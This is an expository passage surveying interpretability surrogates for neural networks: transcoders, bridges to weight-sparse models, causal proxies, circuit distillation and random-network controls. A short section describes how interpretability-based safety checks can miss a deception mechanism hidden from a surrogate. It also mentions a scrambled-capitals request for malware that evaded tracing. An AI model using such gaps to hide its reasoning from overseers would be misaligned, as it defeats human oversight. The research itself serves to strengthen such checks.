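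In broader tests, the researchers disabled features one at a time in the original model on 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The influences predicted by the replacement model had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean the same order. They then made the same small changes inside both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed the activations better, but their responses to these changes were, if anything, slightly less faithful. The researchers suspect that the way they held the model's normalisation steps fixed caused part of the problem.

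These results support the replacement model as a rough guide to the original. They are weaker evidence that its details are accurate, because the tests on particular cases usually changed whole groups of features at the layer where the change had the largest effect.

### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's example uses a layer whose mechanism is known exactly. For each number xᵢ in its input, the layer outputs the absolute value, using two neurons:

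yᵢ = max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, −xᵢ).

For an input of −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. On random inputs with many zeros, a transcoder learns almost exactly these neurons.

Olah then made one input appear again and again in the training data. This input, p, has 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. In a run where p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to p and outputs p. Its contribution has the form

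p × max(0, λ(p · x) − b),

where p · x is the sum of the first three inputs. (This λ is just a weight inside the feature, not the weight of the sparsity penalty.) With λ = 1 and b = 2, for instance, the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1 when the input is p, and 0 if only two of the three numbers are 1 and the third is 0.

The real layer processes p like any other input and has no component that detects it. Memorising p lowers the transcoder's sparsity penalty because one feature activates on p instead of three. The features for the three separate positions shift so that they stay inactive on p. Olah found that memorisation depends on the product of how often the input repeats and how strong the sparsity pressure is.

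The two mechanisms give the same output for p but react differently to a small change. The last column assumes that the other features stay inactive near p.

| | Real layer | Memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| units active on p | 3 | 1 |
| output for 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| output for 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

Lowering the first input affects only the first output in the real layer, but in the transcoder it lowers all three outputs, as if each output depended on the other positions.

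### Jacobian matching

This difference suggested a remedy. A layer's Jacobian at a given input is a table of how fast each output changes as each input changes. For the first three positions at p, the two Jacobians are

| Real layer | Memorising feature |
|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 |

Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the training objective. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two Jacobians, which is 6 here. Computing whole Jacobians for a large model would take a lot of computation, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by the same random list of numbers and compares the results. On average, this gives the same penalty up to a constant.

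The Jacobian plausibly carries some information about mechanism because it depends on how the neurons are wired. For a layer of neurons that replace negative sums with zero, it is a sum with one term for each active neuron, formed from that neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Two layers that differ only in the order of their neurons, or in a rescaling of weights that doesn't affect the output, therefore have the same Jacobian.

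In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three positions remained slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and lists two problems. First, a transcoder can lower the penalty artificially by developing features that are barely active but have large weights, which alter the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. Second, an exact match may be undesirable in a real model. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other concepts, activating it produces one large effect in the Jacobian and nine small ones. The small ones are a by-product of sharing neurons, and a good transcoder should probably leave them out.

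Real language models also memorise some of their training data. If the network has memorised a particular text, a transcoder feature that recognises that text describes the network correctly. But finding such a feature does not show whether the network or the transcoder memorised the text.

### A transcoder that skips a step

Olah's transcoder replaced a single layer. When a feature can write to several layers, it can also leave out a step between them. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show this with a network they built by hand to compute

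(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = max(0, a − b − 1), f = max(0, b − a − 1)

g = max(0, c − d − 1), h = max(0, d − c − 1).

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron,

i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1),

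which is 1 only when both pairs differ.

| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

There are 16 possible inputs, and i is 1 for four of them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16, with up to 32 features at each layer, reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features produced all the outputs. Four of them each detected one of the inputs for which i is 1, and wrote the correct values of e, f, g, h and i directly. The other four each detected that one of the pairs was equal, and cancelled the outputs that should then be zero.

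The transcoder is therefore a lookup table. It has the right values after each layer, but it gets the second layer's value from the original inputs rather than from the first layer's results. Similarly, a sorting program could match merge sort's memory at every step without merging anything, by using the original list to look up each intermediate list.

A simplified version of the shortcut, written out by hand, computes i in one step:

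i = max(0, a − b + c − d − 3) + max(0, a − b − c + d − 3) + max(0, b − a + c − d − 3) + max(0, b − a − c + d − 3).

For the input 1, −1, −1, 1, the second term is 1 and the others are 0, so i is 1, as in the network. If an experimenter sets h to zero after the first layer, i falls to 0 in the network, because e is the only intermediate value left, but i stays at 1 in the one-step version, because it doesn't depend on h there. Lange and colleagues likewise found that the original network stopped working when they cut the link between its layers.

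Transcoders each confined to a single layer did not use the shortcut. The second transcoder could access the first layer's features only through e, f, g and h, and it learned to read those four values, as the real neuron does.

### Why the penalty rewards the shortcut

A faithful transcoder needs an active feature in the second layer whenever the answer is true. The shortcut avoids this by using a first-layer feature that is already active, which can also write to the second layer with little increase in the sparsity penalty.

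The penalty on a feature depends on the length of a single vector containing its output weights for all layers. If a feature writes to two layers with output weights of length 1 for each, the combined length is √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features would have a total length of 2. For 16 layers, the combined length is 4, compared with 16 for separate features. The tanh function lowers the penalty for the shortcut further, because it caps each feature's penalty at λ, however much the feature writes.

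Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, or letting it write only to the next few layers. They had not tested either remedy systematically. A reader commenting on an online version of the study reported trying separate penalties on Qwen 3 models and seeing little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

A lookup table for a larger network might need too many entries to be worthwhile. Four true inputs are easy to list, but a language model receives a practically unlimited variety of texts.

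### Signs of skipping in real language models

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a real language model well enough to repeat the Boolean test, so the evidence from Lange and colleagues is indirect. They first trained cross-layer and single-layer transcoders on GPT-2, with 10,000 features per layer. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the single-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer.

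They then compared existing transcoders for Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. With single-layer transcoders, features at all depths contributed about equally to the model's preferred next token, whereas nearly all the contributions came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder.

The shortcut would produce both patterns. But a cross-layer transcoder is also supposed to move repeated features, such as the chain for Copenhagen, to the layer where they begin. That would shift activity towards early layers without skipping any real step, so we can't tell from these measurements how much of the shift is an error.

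The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and the researchers asked why Gemma 2 predicts "sell" there. In the single-layer transcoders, two groups of features seemed to combine. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the second group, and its account looked like pure recall of a memorised text.

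The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 prompts without them. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. These results are fairly good evidence that the model responds to something more general than the licence text, and that the cross-layer transcoder missed it. Lange and colleagues still allow that the cross-layer account could be right here and the single-layer one wrong.

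Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the same risk in their own example. In the single-layer version, features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforce each other. Neither step appears in the cross-layer version. They write that the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful there if the original model takes these steps.

### Does it matter if the predictions are right?

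In the comments on the Boolean example, one reader wrote that they cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and suggested testing the transcoder on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange agreed that the test would be interesting but called faithfulness a stronger claim than correct prediction on new inputs. Two models could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, so testing them on new multiplication problems would not distinguish them.

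The one-step formula for i shows that both are partly right. It gives the same value of i as the two-layer network for any inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. For example, both give 0.4 when a, b, c and d are 0.8, −0.8, −0.9 and 0.9. Outside that range they can differ. If a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, then e is 2 and the network returns 1, while the one-step formula returns 0. Testing on new inputs may therefore reveal a different mechanism, but a tester could try every input in a wide range and still miss it.

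Another reader asked whether the circuit matters if a one-layer transcoder can solve the whole task. Lange replied that researchers build these transcoders to learn how the original model solves the task, not to get perfect reconstruction.

The first reader's standard is reasonable if the goal is only to predict outputs, but it is too weak for someone who wants to change the network. Setting h to zero gives different results in the two versions, even on an input where their original outputs are the same.

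### Which features belong to the network

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) ask how much of a transcoder corresponds to anything in the layer it replaces. They compare 13 public transcoders with a much simpler alternative, which keeps the layer's real neurons but zeroes all except the few dozen most active on each token.

The transcoders reconstructed the layers' outputs more accurately than the pruned layers did. But when each replaced the original layers, the pruned layers with a trained linear correction kept the whole model's predictions closer to the original's. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves the reconstruction but has little effect on what the model does.

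Many of the transcoder features were copies of single neurons, with nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights. In the Gemma 3 models, about two-thirds of the way through the layers, these copies accounted for 58% to 83% of feature activations.

The first was to compare Jacobians, as Olah had proposed. In one Gemma 3 model, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real layer's, though no sparse substitute could reach 1. The copies alone also reached about 0.3, while the other features alone reached only about 0.05.

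They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the features that appeared in both. In transcoders with a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and roughly half of those were copies of neurons. This is the identifiability problem again. The same network, data and training procedure produced two different sets of features, so the training evidence does not identify either set as the network's own.

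The remaining features still have some value. Transcoders were much better than neurons at finding features for particular two-word phrases. In one test, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase 76% of the time, while this almost never happened with neurons. In another case, the transcoder combined neurons into clear features for the colour red, where the model used three neurons with mixed meanings. Such a combination may describe the network fairly at a coarser level, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents these features.

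They measured responses only to very small changes, not to larger interventions, and their main results cover single-layer transcoders. In a preliminary look at two cross-layer transcoders, they found that features that write more to later layers tended to resemble the network's neurons less. This fits the Boolean example, though they draw no firm conclusion from it.

### When a mechanism is missing from the surrogate

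Barez and colleagues call the general difficulty the proxy fidelity problem, and warn that it grows as researchers rely more on proxies such as transcoders. They worry most about safety checks. If researchers search a replacement model for a mechanism that produces deception and find none, they cannot conclude that the original model has none, because the two models may compute the same outputs differently.

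A negative result is harder to check than a positive one. If a replacement model contains a feature for Texas, researchers can alter the corresponding activations in the original network and see whether the answer changes, but if it contains no feature for deception, they have nothing to alter. Someone searching the Boolean transcoder for the step that combines the two comparisons would find no active feature in the second layer, even though the network's answer depends entirely on that step.

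A replacement model can also lack a mechanism for simpler reasons. Ameisen and colleagues' method does not explain why the attention layers attend to particular positions. When asked to choose which of three dates marked the end of the Second World War, the model answers "B". The traced account shows only that a feature for text following "(B)" led to this choice, not how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers had to look outside that account to find the features that mark the correct answer, which are crucial to the choice. The transcoder also fails to reconstruct part of every activation. This error can be large for unusual inputs, which safety checks most need to cover. When a request for malicious software was written in scrambled capitals, almost everything the researchers traced back to the scrambled text was unexplained error.

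Barez and colleagues propose testing proxies with interchange interventions and training them to respond to swaps as the original network does. They also propose looking for a theorem that limits how much a proxy's computation can differ from the network's when its reconstruction error is small. Such a theorem would need further assumptions, because the transcoder in the Boolean example had no reconstruction error on any of the 16 inputs and still left out the second step. One possible assumption is that no feature writes beyond its own layer. This restriction was enough to prevent the shortcut in the Boolean network, but it would not have prevented the memorising feature in Olah's.

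## Calibrating a surrogate against a network's internals

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs without error and still compute them differently. Before researchers use a surrogate as evidence about a network's mechanism, they therefore need to calibrate it against the network, much as an engineer calibrates a circuit against a platform. The four conditions for drawing conclusions from an analogue make these demands on a surrogate:

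1. The researcher has to state an alignment map between the surrogate's internal quantities and the network's, including their scales. The map has to be simple, because an unrestricted one can align almost any network with any algorithm for the task.
2. The two systems have to respond alike to matching interventions as well as to ordinary inputs.
3. The researcher needs a reason to expect agreement on interventions that nobody has tried. The same physical equation covers the platform and the circuit, but no comparable law covers a decision tree and a network. The nearest substitute is a track record: the method should accept the right explanation and reject wrong ones when researchers apply it to networks whose mechanism they already know.
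4. The claim has to state which inputs and interventions it covers.

### Bridges between a dense and a sparse model

The quotation-mark circuit described at the start comes from an OpenAI project, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, "dense" model that predicts code equally well.

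People can follow some of these circuits, but the circuits belong to newly trained models, not the dense models people use. To connect the two, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and placed a "bridge" before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back. The decoder is a linear map, and the encoder is a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values. The bridges are therefore alignment maps that are too simple to do much of the task themselves.

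Training also uses hybrid forward passes, which start in one model and finish in the other. In some, the dense model runs up to a certain layer, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model computes the rest. In others, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. Let h_d and h_s be the two models' activations at a bridge, f the encoder and g the decoder. Besides learning to predict code, the sparse model and the bridges learn to minimise the sum over all bridges of

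error(f(h_d), h_s) + error(g(h_s), h_d)
+ KL(dense output, output when the sparse model finishes from f(h_d))
+ KL(dense output, output when the dense model finishes from g(h_s)).

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The first line makes the translations accurate, and the other two make the hybrid passes agree with the dense model.

A hybrid pass can reveal a difference between the two sorting programs that doesn't appear in their outputs. Bubble sort's first pass turns 7, 6, 2, 4 into 6, 2, 4, 7. If merge sort takes over there and merges the halves 6, 2 and 4, 7 by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers, the result is 4, 6, 2, 7, which is wrong. But the opposite hybrid succeeds. Merge sort's sorted halves are 6, 7 and 2, 4, and bubble sort can finish from there because it can sort any list.

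Success in one direction is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism, and the same is true of neural networks. Researchers have long compared networks by "stitching", which means translating one network's activations and feeding them into another's later layers. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. One reason this can work, according to Grant (2025) in *Model Alignment Search*, is that the translation only has to find some state of the second network that produces each desired output, and can ignore the variety of states that network normally goes through. Using a method that transfers activity in both directions between networks and also within each one, Grant found that recurrent networks can encode numbers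 differently depending on which number task they learned.

Bridges are stricter than ordinary stitching, because they have to work in both directions and their translations have to match the activations that the other model produces. But their training covers only some of the ways to combine the two models. A four-layer transformer has eight sublayers, counting attention and MLP separately, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model supplies each one. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all of these combinations, but they use only passes that switch models once.

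### Carrying a change across a bridge

If a bridge is accurate, a change that makes sense in the sparse model should have the expected effect in the dense one. To test this, the researchers picked a channel in the sparse model's residual stream that seemed to carry some piece of information. They recorded its activation a on the actual prompt and a′ on a contrasting prompt, and then altered the dense model's activations by

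s × (a′ − a) × r × w.

The list w holds the bridge's weights for that channel, and s is a strength between 0 and 1. The factor r corrects for the difference in typical size between the two models' activations, as the conversion from millicoulombs to metres did for the fast circuit. If a is 3, a′ is −1 and r is 0.5, a change at full strength (s = 1) adds −2w to the dense model's activations.

Both tests used the same four-layer dense model, but each used a different four-layer sparse model. In the first test, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers moved the sparse model's quote-type channel towards its value for a single quotation mark and transferred the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

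The second test used the fact that "while True" needs a colon after it and "return True" needs a new line. One channel in the sparse model was strongly negative throughout lines that began with "if", "while" or "except", which all end in a colon. The researchers gave the dense model code ending in "return True" and carried over to it a shift in this channel towards its "while True" value. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than the probability of a single quotation mark had in the first test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes the results of both tests as consistent with at least partial success.

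The tests are encouraging because the dense model's later layers produced the effects. But the researchers made the quotation-mark change just before the last attention layer and the other change just before the last MLP layer, so very little of the dense model's computation came after either one. The results support the claim that the two models store similar information at those points and that the dense model uses it, but they are not evidence that the models compute it by the same steps.

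The sparse models also led to a correct prediction about dense models, without the use of a bridge. One sparse model tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 20 tokens give 0.1, the same as one bracket in 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to mistake a long nested list for a flat one and close too few brackets. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is a useful prediction about the target's behaviour, although a dense model might make the mistake for some other reason.

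The main obstacle to using the method more widely is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, which would make it infeasible to interpret the largest models completely with this method. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. One suggestion is to train a bridged model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those that involve deception. OpenAI lists extracting sparse circuits from dense models as one of two ways forward, but cautions that there is no guarantee the approach will extend to more capable systems.

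The explanation of the sparse model also has limits. The researchers checked their circuits by fixing everything outside a circuit at its average value. The circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs and also exchanges values that the explanation treats as equivalent. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a later study of such models, found readable explanations of when many individual weights matter, but these do not cover what the weights compute. An account of the dense model depends on the written explanation matching the sparse model and on the sparse model matching the dense one, and a mistake in either match makes the account wrong.

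### Proxies that learn from edited text

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) was an earlier attempt to train a surrogate's internals. It worked with classifiers that rate restaurant reviews. It used a collection of 2,299 reviews that people had edited to change the opinion of one aspect at a time (food, service, noise or ambiance). Including the edited versions, the collection had 15,089 texts.

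One version of the proxy reserves some activations for each aspect. The experimenter starts with a review that praises the service and an edited version that criticises it. The proxy reads the original review while the experimenter overwrites its service activations with those from another review that criticises the service. Training then pushes the proxy's output towards the target classifier's output for the edited review. The proxy also learns to match the target on unedited reviews.

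The proxies predicted the effects of edits well. For a target based on the language model BERT, the average error was 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. But the experimenter makes swaps only inside the proxy and changes only the target's input text. The errors therefore measure how well the proxy predicts the target's responses to different inputs, without using the target's activations.

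The training can even make the proxy's internals less like the target's. The researchers traced which words affected the rating through the activations reserved for noise. The word "loud" stood out in the proxy, but the same activations in the original classifier showed no such pattern. Training had concentrated information about noise in those activations, although the proxy started with a copy of the target's weights. The researchers suggest deploying the proxy instead of the original, since it rates reviews about as well. This is sensible, but the proxy's internal organisation would then explain the proxy's decisions and not those of the model it replaced.

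### Teaching a student the teacher's circuit

Ordinary distillation does not ensure that a student acquires its teacher's mechanism. Haskins and Adams found both shared and missing components when they compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, and *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) examined the same pair on two other tasks. In the first, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". The teacher's circuit for this had collapsed in the student, which on average gave the wrong name a higher score. In the second task, which involves comparing years, the circuit survived, but its largest contribution came from layer 4 in the student instead of layer 9 as in the teacher. The attention patterns of the main head in each model had a correlation of 0.945. The study concludes that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the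 student's fewer layers.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, tried to transfer a circuit from a teacher, Llama3-8B, to students with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. One task was to track objects in boxes. For example, if a text puts the keys in Box C and the phone in Box A, the model should name the keys when asked about Box C. The other task was to work out what characters in a story believe, such as where Sarah thinks her book is after Tom has moved it while she was away.

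The method first identifies the attention heads that matter for the task, and then pairs each relevant student head with a teacher head. Training rewards the student for matching the teacher's answers and for making paired heads similar:

loss = error on the teacher's answers + λ × sum over pairs of (1 − CKA).

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two heads over a batch of inputs. It is 1 if the similarities between the inputs' activations follow the same pattern in both heads, even if the activations themselves differ by a rotation or a change of scale, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. The researchers updated only 11% to 15% of the student's heads.

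The table gives the share of correct answers. The teacher scored 0.85 on boxes and 0.76 on beliefs.

| What the student learned from | Boxes, 1B | Boxes, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no further training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| answers, updating all weights | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| answers, updating circuit heads | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| answers and randomly paired heads | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
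| answers and whole layers | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| answers and matched heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Matched heads gave the best results in every column, and random pairs did worse than no training. So the benefit depends on the choice of pairs, not just on training the model to resemble the teacher.

The student could give better answers without using the teacher's mechanism, so the researchers also examined the smaller student's internals on new box prompts.

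| | Before training | Answers only | Answers and matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA of paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| rank correlation of causal importance | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The rise in CKA is the least informative result, because training directly rewarded it. The last row is better evidence. It compares the effect of intervening on each student head with the effect of intervening on its partner in the teacher. The correlation of 0.55 suggests that the paired heads came to play more similar roles, but considerable differences remain, and the test covered only one stage of the circuit.

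The pairing rule can also match heads that differ in importance. The researchers measure the effect of removing a head from either model relative to the student's normal accuracy. This baseline cancels when they compare two heads, so the rule pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models with the same accuracy. Suppose removing one head lowers the teacher's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.70, and removing another lowers the student's from 0.72 to 0.70. The rule treats these heads as a perfect match, although removing the first lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points and removing the second lowers it by 2. Two equally important heads can also have different functions. Wadhwa and colleagues call the rule heuristic and expect that better ones are possible.

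A newer method, *OPMD* (2026), uses the effect of the teacher's intermediate information on the student's computation instead of direct similarity. It trains small translators that insert this information into a frozen copy of the student, in a form that the copy's later layers can use. The student then learns from this combined system, and the researchers discard the teacher and the translators afterwards. As with stitching, information that helps the student's later layers may play a different role in the teacher.

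Both methods are better suited to building a model than to explaining one. Circuit distillation requires researchers to have already found a circuit in the teacher, so it cannot reveal the mechanism of a teacher that nobody has analysed. It could, however, give a company a small model that works partly like a teacher the company understands.

### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work the same way without first describing how they work. They consider two explanations equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. To apply this principle, they make variants of each model by altering components outside the task's circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. They then measure how well a linear map can turn each model's activations into the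 other's.

If two models share a mechanism, a variant of the first should be no closer to its own sibling than to the second model. In each of n trials, the method makes one such comparison from each model's side. If s is the number of comparisons in which the sibling is closer, the score, which they call congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

The score is 1 if siblings are closer in half of the comparisons (s = n) and 0 if they are closer in all of them (s = 2n). With 100 trials, if siblings are closer in 180 of the 200 comparisons, the score is 0.2.

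Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks whose mechanism they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it and turned each into a transformer. Four of the algorithms sort the list and check the result, and two find duplicates by counting. They then produced 100 networks for each algorithm, with different designs and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers gave almost no indication of which algorithm they used.

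The method distinguished between the algorithms. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting one. The score therefore also reflected how closely two algorithms were related, which is useful because whether two networks share a mechanism can depend on the level of description.

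Sun and Toneva then tested real language models on the "John and Mary" task. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the small and medium versions of GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. They conclude that researchers could study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to learn how the 2.8-billion-parameter one does this task.

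Two details weaken this as an example of a small model standing in for a large one. First, Sun and Toneva made the variants using earlier studies that had found the circuits in these models. A researcher with a new large model would first need to find its circuit, or at least the components that do not matter, which is much of the work the small model was supposed to save. Second, Pythia-160M, the proposed stand-in, had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 medium, which uses a different circuit according to the earlier studies. Sun and Toneva cannot explain this, though they suggest that some heads in the two models may resemble each other.

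They also prove limits on what similar activations can establish. Roughly,

distance between explanations ≤ spread₁ + spread₂ + distance between activations + error terms.

The spread of an explanation is the greatest difference between any two models that fit it. A detailed explanation has a small spread, so similar activations imply similar explanations. An explanation such as "it adds the numbers" fits so many models that its spread is very large, and the bound guarantees almost nothing. The proof also requires that the two models give similar outputs and that small changes in a circuit cause only small changes in the activations.

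### Networks with nothing to find

A calibration method must also pass a test on networks that contain no relevant mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

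Analyses of neural networks can produce similar false findings. In the paper's experiment, a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier trained on the activations could predict to some extent whether a sentence was positive, although BERT itself had learned nothing. A random network's activations still carry information about which words it received, and the classifier can learn to predict sentiment from that information. Correcting for the number of tests does not remove this effect.

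To calibrate a surrogate's score, a researcher can repeat the whole analysis on random networks of the same design. If none of B random networks scores as high as the trained network, the probability of such a result by chance is at most 1/(B + 1). With 20 random networks this is 1/21, or just under 5%. Randomising only one block of layers tests whether that block matters, and a partly trained copy can show whether the finding depends on the later stages of training. Many of these controls need no new training, so they are practical even for large models. The perfect alignment scores that Sutter and colleagues obtained on untrained models would have failed the comparison with random networks.

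The same paper's formula for a surrogate's error, given at the start, also lets researchers state the range of a claim. To use it, they have to declare which queries they average over, which surrogates they consider, and how they measure a wrong answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case of the formula in which the queries are swaps and the surrogates are alignments with a proposed algorithm.

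For the loan network, the queries might be swaps of an income-related activation between applicants who earn $20,000 to $60,000. The surrogates might be trees with at most 15 questions, and an error might be a wrong prediction of the network's decision after a swap. A good score would support claims about those applicants and that activation, but not about applicants outside that income range or the network's use of postcodes. The researcher should also report the lowest error that any allowed tree reaches, since even the best tree may do badly, and list all the trees that do about equally well, not just one.

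Random-network controls do not solve the identifiability problem, because two incompatible explanations can both score far above the random networks. The paper distinguishes two causes with different remedies. If the surrogates are so flexible that many fit the same evidence, researchers should restrict the surrogates. If several pathways in the network can each produce the behaviour, researchers need more varied interventions, but they may not know in advance which interventions will separate the pathways.

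### How far researchers have met the conditions

Each of the studies that compared models meets some of the conditions, mostly on small models or narrow tasks.

| | Alignment map | Agreement under intervention | Check against known mechanisms | Range tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | nearly linear bridges | two changes near the output, carried from sparse to dense | no independent account of the dense model | two coding tasks, four-layer models |
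| *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* | reserved activations in the proxy only | edits to the target's text | none | restaurant reviews |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | pairs of attention heads | partial match in the heads' importance | teacher circuits from earlier studies | two tasks, up to 8 billion parameters |
| Sun and Toneva | linear maps between activations | no matching changes in both models | 600 networks built from six algorithms | one artificial task, and one sentence task up to 2.8 billion parameters |

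The first condition is the easiest to meet, because researchers can choose a simple map and write it down. The fourth requires little more than stating the claim carefully. Agreement under intervention is still inconsistent. The replacement models of the previous section have been tested for it more thoroughly than the bridges, and their agreement with the original weakened over several layers. The third condition is the furthest from being met for large models, because nobody has a full account of such a model to check a method against.

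A stronger test of bridges is already possible on small networks. Researchers could bridge one sparse model to a clock network and another to a pizza network, make changes at both early and late layers, and check whether each sparse model predicts the responses of its own network but not the other's. Success would give some reason to trust bridges where the mechanism is unknown, though results on modular addition might not carry over to a large language model.

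The loan network may be small enough for the auditor to test each split in the tree separately, using linear maps, untrained copies of the network, and swaps between new applicants. If only some splits pass, the auditor could describe those as steps the network appears to take for applicants like those tested, and the rest only as a summary of its decisions.

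## Explanation without a shared mechanism

Most surrogates do not meet the conditions for drawing conclusions about a network's mechanism, but people still use them, often with good results. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) describes a surrogate that predicts whether an agent will advance, stay or move back. The researchers built it because simulating 17 agents for 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to a language model. The surrogate receives no text, only numbers describing what the other agents are doing, so it cannot be following the language model's steps. One version wrongly predicted that agents would stay put in some situations where the language model moved. The researchers revised it to distinguish those situations, then tested it without further changes on 44 new runs.

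We can justify using a surrogate like this for prediction without a theory of explanation, but it is harder to defend the claim that a surrogate with a different mechanism explains something about the network. Some argue that a surrogate only has to agree with what people have observed. Others treat it as an idealisation, like a frictionless plane, or as a demonstration of how the behaviour could arise.

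### Agreeing with every observation

Müller and colleagues apply van Fraassen's constructive empiricism to surrogates. They are stricter than usual in requiring a surrogate to reproduce every recorded output, so one with 99% fidelity fails and must be repaired. They are more lenient about unrecorded inputs, for which they require no guarantee, whereas machine-learning researchers normally judge a model on examples held back from training.

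The example is a small network that sorts abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three age groups from seven measurements. The network is right only 64% of the time, but the surrogate has to match its answers even when they are wrong. For each animal, a program runs LIME to find up to three measurements that matter most to the network's answer. It then looks for a "box", a rule that gives a range for each of those measurements and an age group. If no box contains the animal, the program widens an existing box or makes a new one. If a box contains the animal but gives a different age group from the network, the program breaks up the box and moves the animals in it to other boxes. If two animals have the same values on the chosen measurements but the network gives them different answers, the program allows one more measurement per rule and starts again.

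After 4,177 animals and 187 revisions, the program had 20 boxes that reproduced all the network's recorded answers. Müller and colleagues regard these boxes as a store of information from which people can draw explanations. People can read the rule for an animal's box to see why it got its label, or look up the nearest box with a different label to see what would have changed the result.

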